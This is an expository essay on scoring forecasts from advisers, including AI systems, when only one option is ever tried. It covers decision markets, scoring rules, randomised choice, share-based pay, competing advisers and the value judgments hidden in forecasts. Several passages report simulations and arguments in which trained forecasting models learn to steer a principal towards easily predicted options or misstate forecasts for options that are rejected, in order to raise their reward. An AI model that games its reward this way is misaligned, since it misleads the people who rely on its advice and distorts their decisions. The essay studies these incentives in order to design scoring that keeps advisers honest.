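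If the bank had results for every applicant, the best value of $\theta$ would be 0, which gives both groups a 50% chance of repaying. But if $\theta$ starts even slightly above 0, the bank lends only to group B. All of those borrowers repay, so retraining pushes $\theta$ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model now gives group B a 99.3% chance of repaying and group A 0.7%. Every loan the bank makes seems to confirm the model, although it is almost completely wrong about 90% of applicants.

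The error gets this bad because the model is too simple to rate the groups separately. If it had a separate estimate for each group, the estimate for group A would stay at its original value. That failure is milder, but the bank still never finds out that it is turning away good customers.

### How a false forecast can pay

The town's adviser might also give a wrong forecast on purpose, because the adviser influences which forecast will count. Forecasters on Metaculus can't influence Bing's market share and don't know which half of the pair will count, so they do best by answering both halves honestly.

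Boeken and colleagues use traffic to show why a forecaster might be tempted to make a false forecast. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, the forecaster can announce that a terrible one is coming. Drivers then switch to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict, and the forecaster is never penalized for the false forecast about Route A.

The flood barrier gives the adviser a similar reason to lie. Suppose the town values the wetland at 5 million. Given honest forecasts, the town would not build, and the adviser would expect a Brier score of 0.1056. If the adviser raises the 12% to 20%, the town builds, and the expected score improves to 0.0196 because protected towns are easier to forecast. The adviser has this incentive even without caring whether the barrier is built. The lie costs the town 1 million on average, and nobody can check the 20% forecast once the barrier is built.

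Paying for improvements instead of accuracy doesn't remove the temptation. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the market considers more likely to make a profit. Each trader changes the market's forecasts and receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the previous one. The company only pays for forecasts about the option it takes. The last trader sees these numbers:

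| | Market's chance of profit | Trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The scoring rule is a rescaled Brier score, $1 - 2(o-p)^2$, where higher is better. A trader who believes the chance is $q$ and moves the forecast from $p_0$ to $p$ therefore expects to earn

$$2\left[(p_0 - q)^2 - (p - q)^2\right].$$

An honest trader lowers the solar forecast to 1/3. Wind now looks better, so the company invests in wind. The trader earns 0 because they haven't changed the wind forecast, even though they saved the company from a mistake.

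A dishonest trader also lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, but claims that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5. Its records will correctly show that the trader greatly improved the solar forecast.

This lie is risky for anyone but the last trader. Somebody else could restore wind to 2/5 and expect to earn 0.32, and the liar would expect to lose the same amount for worsening that forecast. The trader can instead leave wind alone and lower solar only to 41%, which keeps it just ahead of wind. The expected payment is about 0.21, nearly as much as before, but now the scored forecast is itself false by about 8 percentage points. A later trader would earn nothing by lowering only solar to 33%, because the company would then choose wind and void the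 correction.

### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can fix this in a decision market that always takes the best-looking option. Under this policy, which Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) call the MAX rule in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, every scoring rule will reward a trader for misreporting in some situations.

A trader who can correct only the forecast for a worse option profits only if the decision-maker takes that option, as in the solar and wind example and the earlier case of the two barrier designs. Every strictly proper scoring rule rewards such a correction, so switching rules doesn't help.

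With a single adviser, the result is narrower. Della Penna restates it as covering *symmetric* scoring rules, which treat success and failure alike, as the Brier score does. No such rule can both make honesty the best policy for the chosen option and remove any gain from lying about the others. Under a symmetric rule, honest forecasts of 25% and 75% have the same expected score, and an honest forecast of 50% has the worst. Suppose one option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. An honest adviser gets the first chosen and expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. By claiming that the first has only a 20% chance, the adviser gets the second chosen and expects 0.1875.

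If both options are more likely than not to succeed, the better one is also easier to forecast, and this conflict disappears. So the theorem doesn't mean that an adviser always gains by lying. Some asymmetric rules, which reward success more than failure, also avoid the problem for a single adviser.

No rule can go further and give an adviser a positive reason to be honest about an option that won't be tried. Suppose two advisers agree that the flood risk with the barrier is 2%, but one thinks the risk without it is 12% and the other thinks it is 40%. The town will build the barrier whichever figure they report. Since the advisers agree about everything that anyone will observe, the expected payment for any given report is the same for both. If reporting 12% paid the first adviser more than reporting 40%, it would pay the second more too, so the second would earn more by lying.

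Chen, Kash and colleagues use this argument in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* to extend the impossibility result to every decision rule that can leave an option with no chance of being chosen. Boeken and colleagues add that if the decision-maker might respond to forecasts in any way at all, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honesty even about the chosen option.

### What an AI track record covers

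Developers train AI forecasters on questions that have resolved. The agents in *AlphaBet* (2026) receive a reward based on their negative Brier score. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model on 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, mostly about politics, crypto and finance. The model's reward is one minus the Brier score. Because every question in these sets has an answer, none can test a forecast of what would have followed from a decision that nobody took.

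This training doesn't create the incentive problem, because the events were over before the model answered and it couldn't improve its score by changing them. Even training on open questions, as in the FutureWorld system that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes, should be safe in this respect if nobody acts on the forecasts. The problem arises when a company deploys a system as an adviser and then retrains it, or pays its developer, according to how its forecasts turned out. A system trained this way could learn to favour predictable options without anyone intending it, and without having any view about barriers.

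But even a record free of such incentives covers only what happened after the choices people made. Suppose a town is 90% likely to build a flood barrier, and someone asks whether the town will flood. A forecaster who knows the real risks, 2% with the barrier and 12% without it, will answer 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. Another forecaster, who thinks barriers are useless and the risk is 3% either way, will give the same answer. Both will get the same score on every question like this, but only the first can tell the council whether to build.

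A good record is still some evidence that a forecast is sound. A system that has forecast thousands of events well, including floods in towns without barriers, probably models rivers fairly well. But trusting its 12% forecast means extrapolating from questions that resolved to one that won't. The extrapolation is least reliable for options that people everywhere reject, because no similar case has ever been tried.

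### Honest advisers and missing evidence

Removing the incentive to lie doesn't supply the missing outcomes. The consequence-invariant training that Bengio and his colleagues propose, for example, would stop a system from gaining by steering decisions. But the system could still give an honest estimate that an unprotected town has a 12% risk of flooding when the real figure is 5%. The town would build a barrier that wasn't worth its cost, see few floods and have no reason to doubt the advice.

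Babichenko shows how deep this problem goes with an example in which everyone is honest and the data never run out. A government considers a long series of risky projects. Rejecting a project is worth 2, while accepting it is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so the government should accept projects that are more than 50% likely to succeed. An adviser, such as the opposition party, says what it would do. One of them knows everything the other knows and more, but an outside observer doesn't know which. The observer sees the following pattern, which fits either possibility:

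| Share of projects | Government | Adviser | Observed result | Chance of success if the adviser knows more | Chance of success if the government knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Rejects | Would reject | 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 1/3 | Rejects | Would accept | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 1/3 | Accepts | Would accept | 3 in 80% of cases, otherwise 1 | 80% | 80% |

The two explanations imply different values for the projects in the middle row. If the adviser knows more, those projects were worth 2.6 on average and the government was wrong to reject them. If the government knows more, they were worth 1.8 and it was right. The government rejects them in both cases, so the observer sees a 2 every time and can't work out whether following the adviser would have been better, however many projects there are.

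Part of the difficulty is that the observer sees only choices. Babichenko notes that if both parties also had to forecast the result of whatever the government chose, the better-informed party could show that it knew more by making smaller errors. But an adviser whose extra knowledge concerned only the rejected projects would forecast the accepted ones no better than the government, and so would get no credit for that knowledge.

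## Ways to score advice when only one option is tried

An adviser has no incentive to predict accurately what would happen under an option that the town is certain to reject. The most direct remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen.

### Leaving part of the choice to luck

Suppose the town values the wetland at 1 million. Building then costs 9 million on average and not building costs 12 million, so the town should build. But the council first draws one of 100 tickets, and it builds the barrier on 95 of them and doesn't build on the other 5. It then scores the adviser's forecast for the option it took and divides the score by that option's probability. Dividing by 0.95 hardly changes a score for "barrier", while dividing by 0.05 multiplies a score for "no barrier" by 20.

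Let $B_1$ and $B_0$ be the Brier scores that the adviser would expect if the town were certain to build or certain not to. With the tickets, the adviser expects

$$0.95 \times \frac{B_1}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{B_0}{0.05} = B_1 + B_0.$$

The chances cancel, so the adviser's expected penalty is the same as if the town could try both options and score both forecasts. Honest forecasts of 2% and 12% give an expected penalty of 0.0196 + 0.1056 = 0.1252. Saying 40% instead of 12%, which added no penalty when the town was certain to build, now adds 0.0784. The adviser also gains nothing by steering the town towards the more predictable option, because the total is the same whichever option gets the 95 tickets. In the solar and wind example, the trader who gave a falsely low forecast for wind would lose more on that forecast than they gained on solar.

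Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can give this guarantee if and only if every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen. They compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect a question that is unlikely to be marked, unless it counts for correspondingly more when it is. The council can read the forecasts first and then choose any nonzero odds for each option, as long as the scores use those odds.

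The tickets also remove confounding. Recall the survey that is equally likely to show high risk (a 20% chance of a flood without the barrier and 3% with it) or low risk (4% and 1%). Say many such towns build with a 95% chance after a high-risk result and a 5% chance after a low-risk one. Their records would show:

| | Flood rate with barrier | Flood rate without barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.9% | 4.8% |
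| Each town divided by the chance of its choice | 2% | 12% |

The plain averages make the barrier look nearly useless because most of the towns that built had dangerous rivers. In the second row, each town that built after a low-risk survey counts 20 times, so safe and dangerous rivers carry equal weight. An adviser who must predict before the survey therefore scores best by answering 2% and 12%, the barrier's average effect. Hanson's advice to publish the survey before trading also deals with this bias, but it gives nobody a reason to predict the rejected option's outcome accurately.

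### What the lottery costs

If five tickets in 100 go to the worse option, the town expects to lose 0.05 × (12 − 9) = 0.15 million. The expected loss is smaller when the options are close in value, which is also when the town most needs accurate forecasts. If it valued the wetland at 3.5 million, for example, it would expect to lose only 0.025 million.

The town could reduce the expected harm further by giving "no barrier" a chance of one in a thousand, but the multiplier would then be 1,000, and scores are already very noisy at 20. With a multiplier of 20, the town builds the barrier in 95% of cases, and an adviser who forecast a 12% flood risk without one gets no penalty. If the town goes without a barrier, the penalty is 0.29 when the river stays low and 15.5 when it floods. The average penalty is still 0.1056, but a single result is very weak evidence of the adviser's accuracy. Suppose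 the true risk is 12% and a principal wants to distinguish an adviser who says 12% from one who says 20%, with an average gap of two standard errors between their scores. This would take about 260 decisions if every town went unprotected, and about 5,400 if one in twenty did.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated how learning agents respond to such a lottery. A principal had to pick one of two urns and wanted one with mostly red balls. Agents saw balls drawn from the urns and took turns revising the forecasts. When the principal picked the favoured urn 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, the agents learned to forecast accurately, though the random picks worsened the principal's results.

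When the principal always chose the favourite, most agents working alone still learned to be accurate. Some learned to understate the chances of the urn they knew nothing about after drawing a red ball from the other. In teams of three, the first agent exaggerated the chances of both urns and collected most of the reward, but the later agents corrected the exaggeration and the final forecasts were quite accurate. So a bad incentive doesn't always lead to bad decisions. But these agents had only twelve adjustable numbers each and learned in small steps, and a more capable system would be more likely to find a lie that increases its reward.

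Randomising is unacceptable when the worse option could be disastrous. If a flood would cost 10 billion instead of 100 million, five tickets for "no barrier" would cost the town about 50 million on average. The promise to follow the draw may also be hard to keep. After everyone has agreed that the barrier is worth building, a mayor who draws a "don't build" ticket will want to draw again, so Chen and colleagues call the commitment "possibly noncredible". If the adviser expects a second draw, the adviser again expects to earn nothing for the forecast about the rejected option.

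### Paying the adviser in results

A principal who won't gamble can offer the adviser a share of the results instead. An adviser who gets 1% of a company's profit wants the company to choose the most profitable option, so the company can follow the recommendation.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the principal could also reward accurate forecasts. In their model, an adviser recommends an option and forecasts its outcome, and the principal always follows the recommendation. They prove that if dishonesty never raises the adviser's expected score, the rule can strictly reward honesty about only two features of the options, namely which option is best and that option's expected utility. (It can also reward forecasts of things the recommendation doesn't affect, such as evidence the principal is about to see anyway.) It can't add a reward for accurately forecasting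 the probability of a particular outcome or how widely the results might vary.

This is because such a reward would be easier to earn on some options than on others. In their example, the best option leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while another option leads to a bad outcome for certain. They use a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and a perfect forecast scores 1. With four possible outcomes, an honest forecast for the best option scores 0.25 on average. An adviser rewarded this way will recommend the option with the certain bad outcome, because it can forecast that outcome perfectly.

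For the town, knowing the expected utility is nearly enough. If the adviser expects the barrier to cost 9 million in total and 7 million of that is certain, the remaining 2 million implies a 2% chance of a flood costing 100 million. But if floods could be minor or severe, many combinations of probabilities would give the same average, and the adviser would have no positive reason to report the right one. A council planning its emergency services would want to know how likely each kind of flood is.

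Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's project. For example, the earlier welfare measure averages 99 if the town builds and 98 if it doesn't (with the wetland valued at 3 million). The town sells shares that pay $1 per point, charging $1 for the first, $2 for the second and so on. If the town is going to build, the adviser keeps buying until the price reaches $99, which reveals the expected welfare. The adviser's expected profit is $4,851, compared with $4,753 if it talked the town out of building, so honest advice earns an average of $98 more.

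The drawback of this remedy is that the town no longer scores facts alone, because the payout depends on the welfare measure, which contains $w$. Suppose the council values the wetland at 3 million when the residents value it at 5 million. The adviser will recommend the barrier, forecast its results correctly and earn a profit, even though the town should not have built it. The council can avoid valuing every possible outcome in advance by valuing only the one that occurs, but then the adviser has a reason to care how the council will feel about that outcome, and perhaps to influence that feeling.

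Shares also work less well with several advisers. Hanson's speculators correct an overpriced option by selling it, and they profit if it does badly. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's conditions, no adviser may profit from the project's failure, because that adviser would then have a reason to recommend an option likely to fail, so the principal has to ban short-selling. The principal also can't pay advisers according to how much their reports changed its mind, although being able to do so is one of the attractions of an ordinary prediction market. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying instead for how useful an adviser's information is likely to be, judged before anyone knows what it is.

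So far the adviser has cared only about the payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the indoor venue. Suppose the mayor moves the ceremony indoors at a 40% chance of rain, the forecaster believes 30%, and going indoors is worth $50 to the forecaster. If each 0.01 on the Brier score costs $1, reporting 40% costs the forecaster $1 on average and gains $50. Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster the missing $50 whenever the forecast sends the ceremony to the park, so that the forecaster cares only about the score. This works if the mayor knows the size of the stake. A mayor with only a rough idea of it can limit the incentive to lie but can't remove it. Few principals would know even roughly what stake an AI adviser had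 in a decision, if it had one.

### Setting advisers against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes a way to keep the principal's values out of the payment without randomising. The town hires at least two advisers and pays each for being more accurate than the others. With $n$ advisers and Brier scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$ for the option the town takes, adviser $i$ receives

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} B_j - B_i.$$

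The payments add up to zero. An adviser gains nothing by steering the town towards an option that is easy to forecast, because the rivals' scores improve just as much.

The council also needs a rule for when advisers disagree, and in Hudson's main version it believes the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose the town values the wetland at 5 million, so it shouldn't build, and one of two advisers raises the "no barrier" forecast from 12% to 20% to get the barrier built. The council uses the other adviser's 12% and doesn't build. It can then score both forecasts, and the adviser who lied does worse by 0.0064 on average. If the council believed the least favourable forecast instead, an adviser could block a good option by predicting disaster, and that forecast would never be tested.

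Hudson proves that whenever the advisers are in equilibrium, meaning none could do better by changing only their own forecasts, the town takes its best option and every forecast for that option is honest. Competition also limits errors about the rejected option. Suppose $w$ is 1, so the town should build, and both advisers say the risk without a barrier is 40%. One of them could switch to 8.9%, which is just low enough to stop the council from building. Because 8.9% is much closer to the true 12% than 40% is, this adviser would expect to win by about 0.077. In equilibrium, both forecasts of this risk must therefore be within about three percentage points of the truth.

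This relies on the strong assumption that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Suppose one adviser knows the risk is 12% while the other honestly believes it is 20%. The same trick now pays the better-informed adviser about 0.005, and the town goes without a barrier it should have built. In general, an adviser who knows more than a rival about one option has a reason to get that option chosen. Two copies of the same AI model would have more nearly equal knowledge, but they would also share many errors, and shared errors cancel out of the payments.

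Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight options and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. Models trained on ordinary accuracy learned to steer the principal towards options they could predict. They became very accurate about the chosen options but less accurate across all the options, and the principal's results stopped improving early. Models trained to beat a rival became more accurate about all the options, and the principal's results kept rising. In a second experiment, competition also removed manipulation that models had already learned. It worked faster than only removing the reward for manipulation, provided the two competing forecasts differed slightly. These differences didn't bring dishonesty back, which is mildly reassuring about the equal-knowledge assumption. But they came from random variation within one model,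 and advisers from different companies could have quite different information.

A council with competing advisers can still use a lottery to get better forecasts about rejected options, and the lottery can leave out terrible ones. Hudson shows that choosing at random among only the options the council is willing to take gives the advisers a strict incentive to be honest about those options.

With two advisers, the council can also pay one in shares for a recommendation it always follows, and score the other's forecast of how the recommended option will turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case like this, in which the second adviser can't gain by trying to steer the council's choice because the first adviser's recommendation settles it. The town gets a full forecast for the option it takes, but still needs its values to work out the first adviser's pay.

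### Measuring something that happens either way

The town may be able to avoid the problem by asking how high the river will rise at an upstream gauge, which can be read whether or not the barrier is built. The council can mark two heights on the gauge, the top of the old banks and the top of the planned barrier, and ask an adviser for the chance that the river will pass each. If the adviser answers 12% and 2%, the council will eventually be able to score both forecasts.

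Della Penna points out that with this kind of measurement, a principal can score a recommendation even if it did the opposite. With the wetland valued at 1 million, the losses in millions would be:

| Highest river level | Chance | Loss without barrier | Loss with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the old banks | 88% | 0 | 7 |
| Above the banks, below the barrier | 10% | 100 | 7 |
| Above the barrier | 2% | 100 | 107 |

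If the council rejects advice to build the barrier and the river then reaches the middle range, the council can see that following the advice would have saved 93 million. This assumes that the barrier would have held and wouldn't have changed the level at the gauge. Many decisions, such as whether to replace a chief executive, have no measurement equivalent to the gauge reading.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest scoring advisers on a *proxy*, a signal that is only correlated with the outcome. Suppose a company has to choose between two product lines and has private test results for one of them. It asks the advisers to forecast those results, scores the forecasts immediately, and then chooses using both the forecasts and the results. The advisers' pay doesn't depend on what the company chooses, so they have no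 reason to steer the choice.

In the paper's simulations, the signal was right two times out of three. An adviser who thinks a product has an 80% chance of success should give a 60% chance that the signal is favourable, and one who thinks the product has a 50% chance should say 50%. The company can convert these answers back into chances of success, but the incentive to report honestly is weaker. An adviser who presents a 50% belief as 80% would worsen their expected Brier score by 0.09 if the company scored the product's success directly, but by only 0.01 if it scores the signal. Advisers also get no credit for knowledge that the signal doesn't reflect, such as a competitor's plan to launch the same product.

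A principal without a signal of its own can get one from an adviser, whom it pays with a share of the results. Alternatively, it can ask two advisers for their signals and reward them for agreeing, using their record on earlier tasks to penalise those who always give the same answer. In every version, the advisers' errors must be independent and nobody may leak the signal to the forecasters. When Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the first version with three agents, the decisions took about 5 million rounds of learning to match those of a model that saw all the information. That result shows the scheme can work when the link between signal and outcome never changes, which is unlikely in a real market.

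### Learning from towns that chose differently

If this town builds a barrier, floods in a town with a similar river and no barrier are some evidence about the 12% figure. But confounding can bias the comparison, because towns without barriers may have safer rivers.

In a *natural experiment*, something unrelated to the outcome has influenced the choice. Suppose a government subsidises flood barriers only for towns with fewer than 10,000 residents. Towns just below and just above the limit should have similar rivers, but 80% of those just below build barriers and only 20% of those just above do. If 4% of the towns just below the limit flood and 10% of those just above do, a 60-point difference in building has produced a 6-point difference in floods. The barrier therefore cuts the risk by about 6 / 0.6 = 10 percentage points. An adviser who forecast a 10-point cut before seeing these figures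 deserves some credit.

The town doesn't have to make bad decisions to produce such a score, but the score compares the forecast with an estimate. The estimate is wrong if the limit affects floods in another way, for instance because larger towns also get better drainage. It also applies only to towns near one population size that built because of the subsidy. Finding a suitable rule takes luck, and is unlikely for an option that everyone rejects.

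### Checking forecasts against each other

The last remedy is to check whether the forecasts are *coherent*, meaning that they could all come from one consistent set of probabilities. Suppose an adviser says that the town is 90% likely to build, that the flood risk is 2% if it does and 12% if it doesn't, and that the overall risk is 8%. The first three figures imply an overall risk of 3%, as in the earlier example, so at least one of the four is wrong. This check includes the forecast for the rejected option, and the council can make it before deciding because it doesn't require any outcomes.

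*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by treating a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculating the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from them. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two combined. The two separate probabilities add up to only 78.33%, so a bettor could buy bets on the separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined one, and make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked whatever happened.

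One study tested 15 recent models on 14 related questions about each of 100 cases. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 19.9 cents for the least. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But some of the models may have been trained on the actual share prices, which could have distorted their accuracy scores.

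Coherence also depends on how the questions are asked. In tests on the most coherent model, adding an irrelevant remark, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, could make the answers about ten times less coherent. Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence. A council should ask its questions in separate sessions, because an adviser given all of them together can make its answers about the river consistent without making them more accurate.

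An older study compared different checks. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, correlated ten measures of incoherence with Brier scores for models of that time. They used questions from forecasting platforms and questions generated from news articles. The ranges below cover two ways of measuring each violation:

| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
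|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, times chance of B given A, equals chance of both | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |

The single check that correlates best with accuracy concerns conditional probabilities, which advice about options depends on. But the accuracy scores came from ordinary questions that had resolved, so the correlations suggest only that models with coherent conditional forecasts are good forecasters in general. They don't show that the conditional forecasts are right.

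Forcing a model to be coherent doesn't have the same benefit. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used to adjust them, but neither their coherence on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. Coherence alone would be a poor training target, since a model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. Coherence checks also can't distinguish between the two earlier forecasters who agreed on the town's overall risk but not on whether barriers work, because both are perfectly coherent.

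### One large decision or thousands of small ones

Suppose a weather service sends thousands of flood warnings a year and has two possible wordings. It can send the wording it likes less to a random 5% of households and soon learn how many people moved their cars after each version. Random assignment is the best method here because each mistake does little harm, the noise averages out, and the service doesn't have to assume that its advisers know the same things or agree on how much a car is worth. If a poorly worded message could lead to deaths, the service could randomize only among wordings that its experts consider about equally good.

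A government deciding whether to build a storm-surge barrier for its capital can't reasonably leave the choice to a draw, and it would learn little from one, since it would see at most one result. Shares and competition can still work in principle, even if the decision never comes up again, because they influence what advisers say beforehand. But shares require the government to settle its values first and the adviser to wait decades for most of the payout, while competition requires advisers with nearly equal knowledge. A tide gauge would help more than either, because the government can use it to test forecasts of high water whether or not it builds the barrier.

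A consulting firm can respond today to a payment it expects in thirty years, but a score affects an AI model mainly through training, and a result that arrives that late can't train the model that gave the advice. The model's developer might care about the payment, but would need another way to make the model honest. The obvious way is to train and test it on many small decisions with lotteries, then check that its forecasts about the capital are coherent. The government would still have to trust that a model that learned to forecast accurately about rejected flood warnings is also accurate about a rejected storm-surge barrier.

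## How value judgments enter forecasts and scoring rules

The scoring methods above assume that an adviser can supply forecasts without supplying values. This assumption is open to Tyler Cowen's objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), that values and beliefs aren't so easy to separate. Cowen also predicted there that futarchy could succeed only on a very partial basis.

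Cowen didn't spell the objection out, and it could mean several things. One is that people's preferences distort their beliefs. A resident who loves the wetland, for example, may talk herself into believing that barriers don't work. This is surely common, but if anything it supports Hanson's design, because traders who let their preferences influence their forecasts lose money to those who don't.

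Another meaning is political. Cowen stressed that democracy lets people express themselves and helps maintain morale and cohesion. Residents who vote on a barrier are partly saying what kind of town they want, and voting on the wetland's weight in a formula might not satisfy them. This could be a good reason to reject futarchy, but it doesn't settle whether an adviser can separate forecasts from value weights. Cowen later told a newspaper that bad governance was too complex a problem to solve with predictions alone. Hanson replied in *Cowen Disses Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, that one could say the same about electing representatives.

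The deeper worry is that even an unbiased forecaster has to make value judgments. Cowen said he was less attached than Hanson to the dichotomy between facts and values, but philosophers and statisticians have developed the worry in much more detail.

### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued as follows:

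1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We should demand much stronger evidence before calling the drug safe than before calling the buckles sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. He thought this argument was better than pointing out that scientists choose their research topics or have personal prejudices, since a critic can say that those things aren't part of the scientific method.

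Suppose an engineer must certify whether a flood wall is sound, and the evidence leaves a 20% chance that it will fail. Strengthening the wall would cost 5 million and prevent a failure. If the wall protects the town centre, where a failure would cost 100 million, the engineer should call it sound only if the chance of failure is below 5%. If it protects a car park, where a failure would cost 10 million, the threshold is 50%. On the same evidence, the engineer should therefore call the wall unsound if it protects the town centre and sound if it protects the car park.

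The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought cases like this counted against the first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to children and a vet might give to pet monkeys. The evidence that it contains no active virus could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch must therefore fail either the doctor or the vet, and adopting the strictest standard would fail the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user decide. In the same way, an engineer who reports a 20% chance of failure can advise the owners of both walls.

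Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who determines that the probability is 20% has thereby accepted the hypothesis that it is 20%. Jeffrey answered that it isn't a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis or any other, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his picture doesn't look much like ordinary science. Electrodynamics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

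Rudner's reply seems weak when applied to forecasts. Suppose a hydrologist thinks two models are equally likely to be right, and the flood risk is 4% under one and 20% under the other. She can report 12%, the number that gives her the best expected score, without accepting either model or treating 12% as an established fact.

The reply is more convincing about the work done before anyone arrives at a number. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to the choice of methods and the description of evidence. Her main case was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Whoever classifies a borderline slide risks either a false alarm or a missed danger. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* likewise places this weighing of outcomes "in the very formulation of the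 evidence". The hydrologist faces a similar choice if an old flood mark on the church wall may have the wrong date. In principle she could include that doubt in her forecast, but nobody can do this for every doubtful measurement. An AI system that searches thousands of documents must also discard most of what it finds.

Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by suggesting that scientists hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. The hydrologist might say only that the risk without a barrier is between 5% and 25%. Betz thought that suitably hedged claims could be as secure as the everyday facts that people rely on without worrying about the consequences of error. Someone still has to judge whether the range is wide enough, but this judgment is much less controversial. If a claim has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the only people with a reason to reject it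 are those for whom a mistake would be over 10,000 times worse than needless caution.

Hedging can make a forecast less useful, though. If the town values the wetland at 3 million, it should build when the barrier cuts the flood risk by more than 9 percentage points. If the risk after building is 2%, a range like Betz's implies a cut of 3 to 23 points, so the council wouldn't know whether to build.

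Philosophers still disagree about how much the argument proves. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, holds that Douglas and others haven't refuted Jeffrey. He thinks they also haven't refuted Isaac Levi, who objected that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act.

The argument gives the town good reason to distrust verdicts such as "safe", which hide a value judgment. It is a weaker objection to probabilities, partly because scoring can expose the influence of values. If a hydrologist habitually says 18% when the risk is 12%, because she thinks missing a flood is worse than a false alarm, her forecasts will prove poorly calibrated once enough of them have resolved. But scoring won't reveal the bias if she exaggerates only the risks of options that towns reject, because those forecasts never resolve.

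### Outcomes that need a judgment to define

Values can also enter through the wording of the question. Words such as "harm" and "recovery" both describe and evaluate what happened. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used words of this kind to argue against a strict division between facts and values.

Suppose the town has flooded and the council is comparing two rebuilding plans by the chance that the town will "recover" within three years. An adviser gives these forecasts for two definitions of recovery:

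| | Developer builds new homes | Owners repair old homes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of homes are occupied | 80% | 50% |
| 80% of former residents have returned | 30% | 60% |

If the council picks the plan with the highest chance of recovery, it will choose new homes under the first definition and repairs under the second, even if all four forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Choosing the definition of "recovery" was a value judgment, though the person who made it, perhaps a clerk, may have thought of it as a technical detail.

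The best remedy is to request forecasts of both measurable outcomes and let the council weigh them, so that voters can see the value judgment. But somebody still has to choose which outcomes to forecast, and anything that nobody measures is left out of the decision. For example, neither forecast would show whether the developer's new homes break up old friendships.

Alternatively, the council could keep the word "recovery" and appoint a panel to judge later whether the town has recovered. The law professor Michael Abramowicz proposed something similar for government, called predictocracy, and debated it with Hanson on Overcoming Bias. Markets would predict how evaluators will later judge a policy, so legislators wouldn't need to write a formula for welfare in advance. Abramowicz thought evaluators might make systematic errors about a policy's effects, but legislators might also define welfare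 badly, and it wasn't clear which would be worse. The drawback for an adviser is that each forecast now combines a prediction about the town with a prediction about the panel's values. An adviser who expects most former residents to stay away should still forecast "recovery" if the panel cares only about occupied homes.

### When choices can't reveal beliefs

Working out advisers' beliefs and values from their choices, instead of from what they say, does not fully avoid these problems. As an earlier example showed, one recommendation to build can fit different combinations of beliefs and values. Further choices often help. For example, bets on the river can show how likely an adviser thinks a flood is, but only if the prize is worth the same to the adviser whether or not there is a flood.

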